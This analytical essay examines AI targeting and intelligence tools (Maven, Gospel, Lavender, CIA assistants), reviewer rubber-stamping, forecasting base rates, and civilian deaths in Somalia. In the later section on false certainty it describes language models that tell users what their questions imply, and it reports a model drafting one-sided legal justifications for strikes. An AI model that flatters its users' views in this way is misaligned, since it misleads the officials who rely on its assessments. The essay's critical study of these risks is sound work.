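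An analyst then accepts or rejects each label. CSIS calls this validation, but the check is much narrower than target vetting or target validation. An analyst who accepts the label "truck" has confirmed only that the object looks like a truck. One officer described the work to Manson as "Accept. Accept. Accept." GZERO Media (2026) adds that the officer, an artillery targeter, had begun as a sceptic and could see little of the machine's basis for flagging each object. This is one person's recollection, so it doesn't show how often reviewers work that way.

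Training might help them do better. Early in 2026 the Army was developing a standard eight-hour course for operators, according to the U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*. That is probably enough time to learn the controls, but learning the conditions in which a particular model fails takes longer.

An accepted detection can become a target record, which staff filter, prioritise and pass on. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that commanders can have the system list targets by type, such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. After a strike, the system can review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. A mistake in a target's original folder can pass through those reports into the new list.

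The fifth step matches weapons to targets. An algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons, and in the Pentagon's demonstrations the user compares the options by time to strike, distance and fuel. The order depends on which factor gets the most weight. A nearby jet with a large bomb may rank first by speed but last by expected civilian harm. CSIS lists civilian populations among the things decision-makers need to see and says Maven brings these into the same interface, but the comparisons it describes from the demonstrations concern the attacking force.

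Finally, someone with authority orders the strike in the same interface and watches the result through the same sensors. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this sequence used to take eight or nine systems and that people moved detections between them by hand. The firing unit can also be on the network. In one exercise, according to the Department of War, a rocket-artillery unit received targeting data through Maven while loading its launcher onto a transport aircraft and unloading it.

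*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes moving information by hand as full of inefficiencies and chances for mistakes. But each transfer also gives another person a reason to look at the case, and a single interface removes some of these opportunities for review. They may not have given much protection, since reviewers in several offices passed the Belgrade folder. Removing a handover loses little if nobody was using it to check the case, but the platform doesn't supply the missing check.

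### What a commander sees

A commander who approves a strike in Maven enters the process near the end. The screen shows a map, a target with a label and a location, and some ranked ways to attack it. Probasco notes that the platform can change its interface and restrict data according to the user's role or clearance, so a commander and an analyst may see different information about the same target. By this stage, a developer or a member of staff has chosen a model's detection threshold, an analyst has accepted the label, and someone has picked the criteria for the ranking. The commander can ask about any of these choices, but must first know that they were made.

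The phrase "decision support" covers three different relations between the software and its user. The software in effect decides at some steps, recommends at others, and at the last step only helps a person decide faster.

| Step | The software's part | The person's part |
|---|---|---|
| Searching images | Decides which objects reach anyone's attention | Seldom looks at the rest |
| Labelling | Recommends a label | An analyst accepts or rejects it |
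| Ordering targets | Recommends a ranking | Staff choose the criteria and can change the order |
| Matching weapons | Recommends and ranks options | An officer picks one |
| Approval | Carries the request and the answer | A commander decides |

Arguments about human control tend to focus on the last row, where the software does least, and give less attention to the first, where it acts almost alone. If a model fails to detect a missile launcher, the result is usually a lost opportunity. But if it detects the launcher and misses a group of people beside it, the commander sees a correctly labelled launcher and no indication that anything is missing.

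### What language models added

Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude, Anthropic's language model, to classified networks. Claude reached Maven through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, which connects language models to a customer's data. According to CSIS, Palantir's documents list several tools of this kind. Maven Threads answers questions about documents that users upload, Maven Agent Studio provides assistants with access to the organisation's own information, and Maven Logic lets staff build functions without writing code. Another feature helps officials work through the rules on sharing intelligence with allies. Much of this is office work, but delays in it can hold up an operation.

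Other uses are closer to the choice of targets. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that language models could help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and draft possible responses. They could also look for patterns over time in thousands of detections from the vision models. In a demonstration that Palantir published in 2023, an analyst asks an assistant about battlefield conditions, receives an answer with several proposed courses of action, and uses the same window to start carrying out parts of the plan. The scenario was invented, and the demonstration showed what the company intended to build.

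Patterns found by a model are harder to check than labels. An analyst can check the label "launcher" by looking at the object in the image. To check a model's finding that launchers leave a certain depot every third night, the analyst has to go back through weeks of detections, some of them false, and consider what else would explain the movement. A reviewer who has only a minute can judge whether the finding sounds plausible, but not whether it is correct.

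Accounts of what Claude did during the war with Iran differ. Washington Post sources cited by Capital Brief said that Maven, with Claude embedded in it, provided targeting and target prioritisation in real time. Air Force Times reported that Claude ranked targets "semi-autonomously" and drafted a legal justification for each strike, but gave no source for the legal drafting. CSIS mentions nothing like it among Palantir's tools, although Palantir did not present its list of capabilities as complete. If the claim is right, it affects target validation, because a request for a justification assumes the strike is justified, and a lawyer who starts from the resulting draft will find the case for the strike better developed than the case against it.

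Claude no longer has this role. After a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, officials moved Maven to other models. According to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said in September 2026 that they had finished "months ago". He added that Maven's users much preferred newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok far faster. Michael was a party to the dispute, so his comparison is weak evidence about quality. The change took longer across the rest of the department. Citing the BBC, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) reported that all use of Anthropic's products would end in October, about two months later than planned, because so many systems contained Claude.

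A commander using the same platform in spring and autumn may therefore get answers from different models, which make different kinds of errors. Evidence about how well the language tools worked in March 2026 doesn't apply to their replacements unless someone repeats the tests.

### Claims about speed

The best-known claim about Maven is that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using it matched the performance of a 2003 Iraq war cell that had more than 2,000 staff and that many regard as the most efficient in American history. Probasco reported it from Scarlet Dragon, the exercises in which the 18th Airborne Corps developed the platform. Probasco's team watched one development exercise and, between June 2023 and February 2024, interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors, all groups with a stake in the platform's success.

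The comparison is impressive but loose. Probasco does not define "performance", and practice targets don't hide, move among civilians or shoot back as real ones do. The 20 people also relied on others outside the cell, including at least 21 companies that worked on the software and a government agency that managed the programme. Even a tenth of the reported labour saving would be very large, but the comparison doesn't show whether the targets were right.

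Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, has made a much bigger claim about the same earlier war. In a Bloomberg interview that Democracy Now! replayed, he said that planning about 1,000 targets then took 50 to 100 people six months, and that one person had now done the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. Taken literally, this makes each planner 1,300 to 2,600 times as productive. His figure for the earlier staff is at most a twentieth of Probasco's. The two may have been describing different jobs, since planning a campaign in advance differs from chasing urgent targets. If so, neither figure can serve as a general baseline for what Maven replaced.

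The figures for how much language models speed up targeting all come from Manson. CSIS cites an anonymous official in Manson's book, who said the models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. GZERO Media has Manson reporting a rise from about 1,000 targets processed a day to 5,000. These are probably the same finding. "Processed" could mean anything from listing a target to preparing a strike on it, but it must mean something other than striking, because American forces hit 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 340 a day.

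Army leaders have set a goal of 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose and which to dismiss. If 20 people share the work equally, each has 72 seconds per decision. If a single commander makes them all, as the wording in C4ISRNet suggests, the commander has 3.6 seconds for each. That is enough time to approve a recommendation or reject an absurd one, but not to review the evidence in the target folder.

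### How accurate the detections are

According to Air Force Times, Bloomberg published Pentagon data in 2024 showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time and human analysts 84 per cent. Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are now out of date, as vision models have improved a great deal and Maven's developers worked with the 18th Airborne Corps in 90-day cycles of building and testing. Soldiers told Probasco that they had once noticed an algorithm doing worse as the weather changed, and that the developers had then improved it. But with frequent updates, a reviewer who has learned where one version goes wrong may have to learn again with the next.

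The old figures still help to estimate how much depends on the human check. Suppose that 60 of 100 detections are correct, and that a careful reviewer judges 84 per cent of both the correct and the incorrect ones accurately. The reviewer will accept about 57 detections, of which about 50, or 89 per cent, will be correct. If the reviewer accepts everything, the rate stays at 60 per cent. In bad conditions such as snow, with only 30 of 100 detections correct, the careful reviewer accepts about 36, and 11 of them are wrong. Even this result is optimistic, because it assumes that the reviewer remains 84 per cent accurate when snow obscures the reviewer's view too.

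A model's accuracy depends on where it is used. *Point, click, destroy* reports that models with a 70 per cent success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people stood out less against green jungle than they had against dusty ground. In Ukraine the models had trouble with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. A commander who trusted the software in one theatre would have been wrong to rely on it as much in another.

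The software may give no sign of the change. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting model was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions but reported 90 per cent confidence. Major General Daniel Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data, according to Air Force Times. The model was separate from Maven, but its confidence score clearly should not have been read as a probability.

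The figures officials gave in 2026 measure users, targets and speed. Errors are harder to count because someone must establish afterwards what each object really was. CSIS states that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but gives no measurement of either. Comparing error rates before and after units adopted the platform would help show whether the claim is true.

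### Ukraine's Delta

Ukraine's main battlefield platform, Delta, grew out of volunteers' work and now belongs to the defence ministry. It puts drone video, satellite images, sensor data and reports from troops on a shared digital map, and software can mark military equipment in the video. Delta mainly lets units see what their neighbours have found and agree on who will strike it, so it helps people make decisions more than it recommends them.

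Ukrainian experience also suggests that automatic detection is limited against an enemy who hides. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of a Ukrainian company that builds semi-autonomous drones, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because of camouflage. His company leaves the final strike to an operator. His estimate is more credible than most vendors' figures because a manufacturer has little reason to understate its product's performance.

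### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's military has used two systems in Gaza, Gospel and Lavender. Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) recommends buildings and other structures as targets, while Lavender, by most accounts, marks people. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, treat both as decision-support systems and caution that people without privileged access can hardly establish what part such a system played in a particular strike. Nearly all public information about the two comes from the Israeli military or from anonymous officers.

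The military described Gospel on its own website in November 2023. The system automatically extracts up-to-date intelligence and produces a recommendation for an analyst. The stated aim is for the recommendation to match the analyst's own identification completely. A match is good evidence that the recommendation is right only if the analyst reaches a view before seeing it, because seeing it first may influence the analyst to agree. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, has said that such a system produced 100 targets a day during the fighting of May 2021, when the military had earlier found about 50 a year in Gaza.

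The main account of Lavender is an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, which +972 Magazine published in April 2024 and which relied on six Israeli intelligence officers. According to them, the system used mass surveillance of Gaza's population to give almost everyone there a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Its developers trained it on data about known members to find others who resembled them. Possible signs included sharing a messaging group with a known militant, or often changing phones or addresses, which many people do in a war for other reasons.

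Someone has to choose a threshold to turn scores into a list. The officers told Abraham that the number of people marked rose and fell with the threshold, and that at its peak Lavender marked about 37,000. Lowering the threshold adds people whom the evidence connects more weakly to an armed group, so a demand for more targets, which the officers also described, tends to produce a worse list. The model ranks the names, and a commander who sets the threshold decides how many of them become suspects. The commander makes this decision about thousands of people at once, before anyone has looked at an individual case.

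The officers said the military approved wide use of Lavender after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90 per cent of them correct. If that rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. The rate depended on who counted as a militant. One source told Abraham that the training data had included employees of Gaza's interior ministry, whom that source did not consider militants. A check that used the same loose definition would have counted such people as correct.

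The officers and the military gave conflicting accounts of human review. Several of the officers said that they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, since the armed groups had no women in those roles. They were not required to examine the raw intelligence behind the score. The military replied that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the conditions of international law and the military's directives.

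Part of this disagreement may be between rules and practice. A directive can require an independent examination while a tired officer with a long list spends 20 seconds on it, in which case one side would be describing the rule and the other the practice. That can't explain the dispute over scoring, because the system either rated people or it did not. On scoring, the officers' version has some support from the military's own side. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, a data-science chief from Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, described a tool that started from known members of a group, found people with similar features, ranked them and applied a threshold. He presented it as an aid to intelligence officers. His description fits a recommendation system well, but it doesn't establish how long officers spent reviewing the recommendations.

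## Machine learning in assessments for national leaders

Targeting software deals with narrow questions, such as whether an object in a picture is a missile launcher. A head of government deciding whether to go to war needs to know what another government intends and how it would respond to force, neither of which a sensor records. In *AI and Expertise*, Martin describes intelligence as leaders delegating "their senses and sense-making" to a service that can do what they cannot.

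In this delegated work, agencies use or plan to use machine learning to sort and translate raw material, draft and check assessments, forecast attacks, and model foreign leaders or the options open to their own leaders. A briefing may identify a forecast as such, but nobody tells a president which program translated an intercepted phone call.

### Sorting and translating

The CIA uses AI to pick out relevant material, translate it and transcribe recordings, according to Ewbank (2024), formerly the agency's head of digital innovation. One of its tools, OSIRIS, also writes annotated summaries and lets users ask follow-up questions. An Associated Press story in Fortune (2024) reported that thousands of analysts across American intelligence agencies were using it on unclassified material.

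Machine transcription, translation and summarising determine what an analyst reads and in what words. An officer who says on the phone that his unit "ought to be ready by Friday" may be giving an order, making a prediction or complaining. A translation has to convey one of these meanings, and an analyst who doesn't know the language can't tell that the others were possible. Errors also build up when one model's output goes into another. If a transcriber, a translator and a summariser each preserve the sense of a crucial sentence 95 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, the sentence reaches the analyst with its meaning intact about 86 per cent of the time.

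A different weakness of sorting is that it can keep directing analysts to the same kinds of reports. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, a 2024 study by Hughes, Carter and colleagues for the Alan Turing Institute's security centre, compares this to searching one haystack repeatedly while ignoring the rest of the field. In 2002, a program trained on reports that analysts had found useful would probably have ranked those about Iraqi centrifuge parts above those about Iraqi rockets.

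Agencies still have to sort their material somehow. Officials told Hughes and colleagues that time pressure already confines analysts to the sources they think most relevant, so the alternative to a machine's ranking is an analyst's hurried guess. Staff can test the ranking with little effort by reading a random sample of the lowest-ranked material.

### The CIA's first AI-generated report

On 9 April 2026 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, told a conference in Washington that the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. He also said it had run more than 300 AI projects the year before. According to Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), he promised AI "coworkers" that would draft key judgements, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the agency's tradecraft standards. He said officers would manage teams of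 AI agents within a decade.

Some journalists made stronger claims than others about AI's role in the report. Government Executive wrote only that the CIA had used AI to generate it. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, citing Politico, called it "fully autonomous", and Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) said that no person had been involved. That is hard to take literally, since someone presumably chose the subject and decided to issue the report. None of these accounts names the subject or the readers, or describes any review.

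The report may not have been an assessment. Legal Tech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution* (2026), a blog post by someone who heard the speech, called it a milestone for the Directorate of Operations, the part of the CIA that runs spies. That directorate mostly issues raw reports of what sources have said. A blog post is weak evidence for such a detail, but the difference is large because judging whether a country will attack requires deciding whom to believe, as well as reporting sources' accounts accurately.

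Ellis's plans for drafting matter more than this one report. Readers of a long estimate, such as the one on Iraq, tend to rely on its key judgements, so drafting them is hardly a basic task, although Government Executive described the assistants' work that way. An analyst who starts from a fluent draft may also spend the available time improving its sentences instead of examining its conclusion. Hughes and colleagues describe a related danger, which they call anchoring, in which a first AI-enriched report of an imminent attack could keep influencing leaders' views after human analysts had judged the risk to be lower.

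Checking tradecraft is a more promising use. A program can flag a sentence that states both likelihood and confidence, which Directive 203 forbids, or a claim that has no source. It would not have flagged Curveball's claims, which did have a source. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards* raises the research question of how to verify that a language model's own summaries meet the directive's standards of objectivity, political independence and traceability. If the CIA uses one model both to write a draft and to check it, the check may miss the errors that the model tends to make.

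The choice of model may also affect the conclusion. Ellis said that the CIA wanted several suppliers, so that no single company could constrain it. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that different models interpreted world issues differently, in some cases reflecting opposed worldviews. Two analysts using different models could therefore receive different first drafts from the same evidence. The differences would be useful if the analysts compared the drafts, but otherwise the choice of model would influence the assessment without being recorded.

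Later statements point to faster adoption. On 30 June, CIA Director Ratcliffe (2026) said in *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* that the agency would take "smart risks" with AI and correct its course as it went, while people would still make the decisions. In September, Ellis said the agency was already giving officers advanced models, according to MeriTalk. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal, proposes that collection, analysis and dissemination happen at the same time. That would shorten delays but could leave less time for review.

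### Whether any of this has reached a president

No public evidence shows that an AI-drafted assessment or an AI forecast reached a president before a decision to use force. In his speech to a technology industry audience, Ratcliffe credited the CIA with the intelligence behind the capture of Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela, the 2025 strikes on Iranian nuclear sites and the rescue of an American airman in Iran. He also praised AI at some length, but he didn't connect it with any assessment that went to the president.

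His silence is weak evidence that nothing of the kind has happened, because presidential briefings stay secret for decades. The public learned how the agencies had briefed George W. Bush on Iraq only because a commission obtained some of the articles. Material that AI has only sorted or translated is more likely to have reached a president. The CIA was using AI for both tasks by 2024, so some of the results have very probably gone into presidential briefings, without a label and without anyone thinking it worth recording.

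### Forecasts of attacks

A forecasting model learns which conditions came before past attacks and searches new data for them. American intelligence officers in Afghanistan began building one, Raven Sentry, in 2019 to warn of attacks by the Taliban and other insurgents. It used unclassified material such as news, social media, weather data and records of earlier attacks. Thomas Spahr, an Army colonel who later wrote about the project, said that attacks were more likely in warm, dry weather with little moonlight.

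According to Spahr, by October 2020 an attack followed about 70 per cent of the time when the model gave its highest rating, a probability of 80 to 90 per cent. He judged that the model performed similarly to human analysts but worked much faster. The 70 per cent figure is unusually informative because it compares the model's stated probabilities with what happened. The model was overconfident, but a commander could correct for this by reading "80 to 90" as 70. The figure doesn't show how many attacks came without a warning.

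Raven Sentry went out of use when American forces left Afghanistan in 2021. Insurgents there had attacked often enough to give its developers plenty of examples, an advantage that nobody forecasting a war between states will have.

Rhombus Power, a Silicon Valley company, first drew attention with an analysis of Chinese fentanyl trafficking. Fortune reported that the analysis found twice as many companies and 400 per cent more people in illegal or suspicious activity than human analysts had. These figures are less impressive because "suspicious" is a loose category. The same article said that the company later gave a US government client an 80 per cent probability of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, four months before it happened. The podcast Intel at the Edge discusses the company's work on threats to undersea cables and satellites.

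The Ukraine forecast was right, but one success is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. The forecast gave the invasion a probability of 80 per cent, only 1.6 times the 50 per cent that someone who knew nothing might have given. Twenty forecasts at 80 per cent, of which about sixteen came true, would be much better evidence, but the company has not published such a record. American agencies were reaching the same conclusion that autumn from their own sources, so it is unclear what the forecast added.

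### What an alarm is worth

Suppose an agency uses a model to watch a neighbouring state for preparations to attack. The model detects 95 per cent of preparations and gives a false alarm in 2 per cent of quiet weeks. Preparations occur in 1 week in 500. One week the alarm goes off, and an official who has heard of the model's 95 per cent success rate tells the prime minister that an attack is almost certainly coming.

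Out of 50,000 such weeks, 100 would contain preparations, and the model would catch 95 of them. It would also raise false alarms in 2 per cent of the other 49,900 weeks, or 998. Of the 1,093 alarms in total, 95 would be correct, or about 9 per cent. Over a decade, the agency would see roughly ten false alarms for every real one.

Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives the same answer in a form that is easier to adapt. An alarm is 47.5 times as likely in a week of preparations as in a quiet week (0.95 divided by 0.02). The odds before the alarm were 1 to 499, so the odds after it are 47.5 to 499. If the starting point changes, the same alarm means something quite different:

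| How often preparations occur in weeks like this one | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 500 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 32% |
| 1 in 5 | 92% |

The last row might describe a crisis in which other evidence has already made analysts suspicious, and the model is very useful there. In calm years, it is useful mainly when it raises no alarm, because a week without one lowers the estimated chance of preparations from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 9,800.

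A single alarm puts the chance of preparations at 9 per cent, far below the 60 per cent threshold for striking first in the earlier invented example. A second alarm, from another model with the same error rates, would raise that chance to about 82 per cent if the two models' errors were independent. If both models had mistaken the same exercise in the same satellite images for a mobilisation, the second alarm would add almost no evidence.

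Preparations also don't always end in an attack, because governments may mobilise to threaten others or to defend themselves. If half of all preparations led to attacks, even two independent alarms would raise the probability of an attack to only 41 per cent, which is below the threshold.

### Scores, likelihood and confidence

The official mistook the model's catch rate, which describes its performance on past cases, for the probability that this alarm was right. The model's score can cause a similar mistake. Real preparations are so rare that developers might train the model on a collection in which half the weeks contain them. Suppose the model gives this week a score of 0.98, and that the score is perfectly calibrated for that collection, meaning that 98 per cent of the collection's weeks with that score contained preparations. Outside the collection, preparations occur in only 1 week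 in 500, so the same evidence gives a probability of about 9 per cent.

Analysts use "likelihood" to mean the 9 per cent, adjusted for whatever else they know. On Directive 203's scale this is "very unlikely". A briefer who turned the score directly into words would write "almost certain", even though the developers had made no arithmetic error.

Confidence is how much the analysts trust the 9 per cent figure. Suppose the catch rate comes from only 20 historical cases, of which the model caught 19. The true rate could be as low as 75 per cent, but this matters little because an alarm would still be right about 7 per cent of the time. The false-alarm rate matters more, because doubling it to 4 per cent would roughly halve the figure. The base rate matters most, and nobody can measure it well for an event that has happened only a few times in a generation. An analyst might reasonably write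 that preparations are very unlikely and, in a separate sentence, that confidence in this judgement is low.

A model can also get worse after testing, and no score shows this by itself. Hughes and colleagues cite research in which models degraded over time in 91 per cent of cases, as new data diverged from their training data.

Their proposal for conveying technical uncertainty to leaders is less convincing. Analysts would reduce a model's error measures to two, accuracy and historical consistency, and combine them into a single "statistical confidence" rating, which would help them choose both the likelihood word and the confidence statement. This is convenient, but it uses one number in two judgements that British and American analysts take care to keep separate. It could also give a useless model a high rating. In the invented example, a model that never raised an alarm would be right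 in 99.8 per cent of weeks, with perfect consistency.

### Modelling foreign leaders and options

The New York Times reported in January 2025 that the CIA had built a chatbot that let analysts question virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. An analyst could try out a threat or an offer on a virtual leader and collect possible replies, including some that colleagues might not have thought of.

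A model of a foreign leader can draw only on what the leader has said and what others have written about him. A model of Saddam Hussein built in 2002 from his speeches and American intelligence reports would probably have given evasive answers about weapons, because the reports described him as hiding them. An analyst who took those answers as support for the reports would be counting the same evidence twice. It is safer to use such a model to produce ideas that analysts then test against other sources.

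Modelling options raises a similar problem. In the first-strike calculation, if a simulation lowers the harm from the enemy's reply from 40 units to 25, the threshold falls from 60 per cent to 50. An assumption about how many enemy missiles would survive can change the decision as much as new intelligence about the enemy's plans, but a leader is less likely to ask about it. The best-documented software of this kind serves commanders. Researchers have also tested language models as advisers in simulated crises, in experiments covered in a later section.

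### How senior British officials responded

Hughes and colleagues did their study between June 2023 and January 2024 for GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which supports the Joint Intelligence Committee. Thirty analysts, assessment staff and other officials took part in interviews and focus groups. Sixteen senior officials then received assessments based on the output of an imaginary but technically plausible classifier, in an exercise about a threat to election security.

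The officials questioned this material much harder than they usually question intelligence. All of them were uncomfortable with outputs that nobody could explain, and they wanted corroboration from sources that people could interpret. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to determine why. Most considered its output a reason to investigate further but insufficient by itself for a high-stakes decision.

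This caution looks sensible, and the Iraq record suggests that officials would benefit from more of it with human sources too. But they would probably be less cautious in practice than they were in the exercise. They knew that researchers were watching, as Hughes and colleagues acknowledge, and they knew that the event was about AI and which material had come from a model. Participants in the wider study generally thought that a finished assessment needed to include little more than a statement that AI had been used, since the analyst remains responsible for allowing for its errors. A minister who reads only that statement in a crisis may not ask any of the questions that the sixteen officials asked.

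Their technical knowledge also varied widely. Those who had some led the discussion, and others dropped out of parts of it. One said they knew "so little about AI" that they did not feel able to decide. Hughes and colleagues therefore recommend assessments in plain language with technical details available on request, formal accreditation for models, training, and short optional briefings just before important decisions. Plain language and accreditation would help every reader, but the optional briefings would probably attract the people who need them least, and a leader with two hours to decide may not have time for one.

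The study also gives a reason to use these tools. British standards require assessments to be comprehensive, and an agency that can't read most of what it collects will miss things. Hughes and colleagues argue that refusing a tool that demonstrably finds more could breach the standard. That is right, but it applies only to tools that testing has shown to find more, and they found that the government had not yet organised that sort of testing.

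### Scarce information

Sarah Logan, an international relations lecturer and former intelligence analyst for the Australian government, raised a more basic objection in the seminar announced in Australian National University's *Tell Me What You Don’t Know* (2024). She argued that language models would worsen two problems inherent in intelligence analysis, information scarcity and epistemic scarcity. Information scarcity is a lack of information about what others are hiding. Epistemic scarcity can be understood as a lack of grounds for knowing what the information means or whether to believe it. Logan attributed the added risk to the wider information environment, particularly the growth of private companies in data markets and the changes in intelligence after the attacks of September 2001.

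Little public writing describes a closed government's war plans, and much of it is guesswork by outsiders or deception by the government. A model trained on it will tend to reproduce the most common view. If an agency also buys data from several companies that got it from the same source, the model may count that one source as several that agree, as readers of the Iraq articles did.

Dover, in *The impact of large language models on intelligence*, describes nearly the opposite problem: analysts face too much information, and adversaries can manipulate the models that process it. Both accounts can be true, because an analyst can have a million documents about a country's army and none about whether its leader has decided to use it. Manipulation makes the shortage worse, since an adversary can add documents more easily than an agency can recruit a source. *The Promise and Peril of Artificial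 Intelligence* (2024), in the CIA's journal, quotes the remark "If it were a fact, it wouldn't be intelligence" from Michael Hayden, a former director of the agency.

Logan's argument is strongest against a model that works from its training alone. Agencies can instead connect a model to their own classified reports and require it to cite them, which makes its claims easier to check. This helps an agency find information it already has, but doesn't help with missing information unless analysts also use the model to list evidence they would expect if a judgement were true but have not seen. An analyst with such a list in 2002 might have noticed how little direct evidence there was of the weapons themselves.

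### Wider debate or false certainty

Supporters of these tools say they could preserve doubts that finished reports now leave out. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* points out that reports usually omit the hypotheses an analyst considered and the weaknesses of the sources, because nobody has had time to record or read them. With AI, analysts could keep a searchable log of this material, and a president's adviser could ask why the analysts had rejected a peaceful explanation for troop movements. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, warns that the agencies may otherwise become obsolete.

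Officials in the Turing Institute study also suggested using AI to challenge an assessment's conclusions before it goes out. This might help against groupthink, in which members of a group stop questioning a shared assumption, as British officials did before the Iraq war. A language model could have written the case that Iraq had no banned weapons in minutes, and no analyst would have had to risk their career by writing it. But someone would have had to ask for that case, and a senior official would have had to answer it. Without a rule requiring an answer, officials might have used the paper only to show that they had considered the alternative.

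One criticism of these tools is their authoritative tone. Pfaff (2026), in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, warns that this tone may lead analysts to give AI-generated assessments too much weight, and that models produce many convincing but wrong hypotheses. Di Martino and Ford (2024), writing about diplomacy in *Navigating uncertainty*, argue that AI applications obscure uncertainty by presenting one of several possible answers as authoritative. Developers and users can reduce this problem by asking for several answers with reasons, but busy readers still want a single answer.

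People who present the output can add to the effect. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why human expertise still matters in the age of AI certainty*, experts who fully embraced such technologies made the future look so certain that laypeople saw no need for expert guidance. Experts who used the output selectively kept some of the uncertainty visible. The research did not concern intelligence, but a briefer who has ten minutes to show a president an animated forecast faces much the same temptation to make the future look certain.

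Another danger is that language models may learn to support whatever view a question implies, because developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often rate agreement highly. An adviser to a president who wants a war could ask a model for the evidence that the enemy is about to attack and get a well-organised brief that is accurate but mostly irrelevant.

Human analysts have the same failing for different reasons. Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, argues that firings and revoked security clearances are teaching American intelligence staff that only silence will protect their jobs. A model has no job or clearance to lose, but officials choose it and write its instructions. A Politico report reposted in Simple News Channel's *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze* (2026) notes that President Trump and Ratcliffe have promised to remove an alleged left-wing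 tilt from the agencies' work. An instruction about what counts as balanced, written into an assistant that every analyst uses, would affect all their drafts at once, whereas pressure on human analysts has to work on many people, some of whom will resist or complain.

Inspectors could at least read that instruction if the agency kept it. They could also test the assistant by giving it the same reports twice, asking once whether the enemy is preparing to attack and once whether the enemy is only holding an exercise. If its estimate of the probability of an attack changes with the question, the assistant is responding to the person asking as well as to the evidence.

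## The record of strikes in Somalia and Iran

Evidence about whether targeting software helps or harms has to come partly from actual strikes, and two American campaigns provide some. US forces in Somalia received Project Maven's first models in 2017. In Iran, US forces used the Maven Smart System from the first day of the war that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026.

### Somalia before and after Maven

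In November 2026, Airwars, a London group that records civilian deaths in war, published *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis of American strikes in Somalia. It compares the two years before December 2017 with the two years after. According to Manson's book, that was the month Maven's models reached Baledogle, an airbase that housed US special forces. The Intercept published a version of the analysis as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. A blog post about that version, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), lists the counts.

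| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reports of dead or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths comes from the rise in the number of strikes. At the earlier average rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 deaths reflect an increase of about a third in deaths per strike. This second increase is less certain. The proportions in the last row correspond to about 9 harmful strikes before December 2017 and a little over 30 after it, and chance alone would produce a gap that large between the proportions about a quarter of the time.

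In 2017, shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, a strike there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules, let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and increasingly used private contractors. These changes could have increased the number of strikes and made each one more dangerous, even without new software.

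The analysis can't separate these causes, and Shabibi doesn't claim that it can. Monthly counts might help a little. The looser rules came first, so they cover part of the "before" period, and a jump in strikes during those months would suggest that the rules caused it. A better test would compare strikes made with and without Maven under the same rules, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

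Maven's arrival date also doesn't show when troops began relying on it. The troops in Somalia disconnected the early software, so it probably had little effect on whom they struck for part of the "after" period. Colin Carroll, who ran Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known wars. That may explain why the Pentagon tried unfinished models there, but it also means commanders elsewhere might have used them differently.

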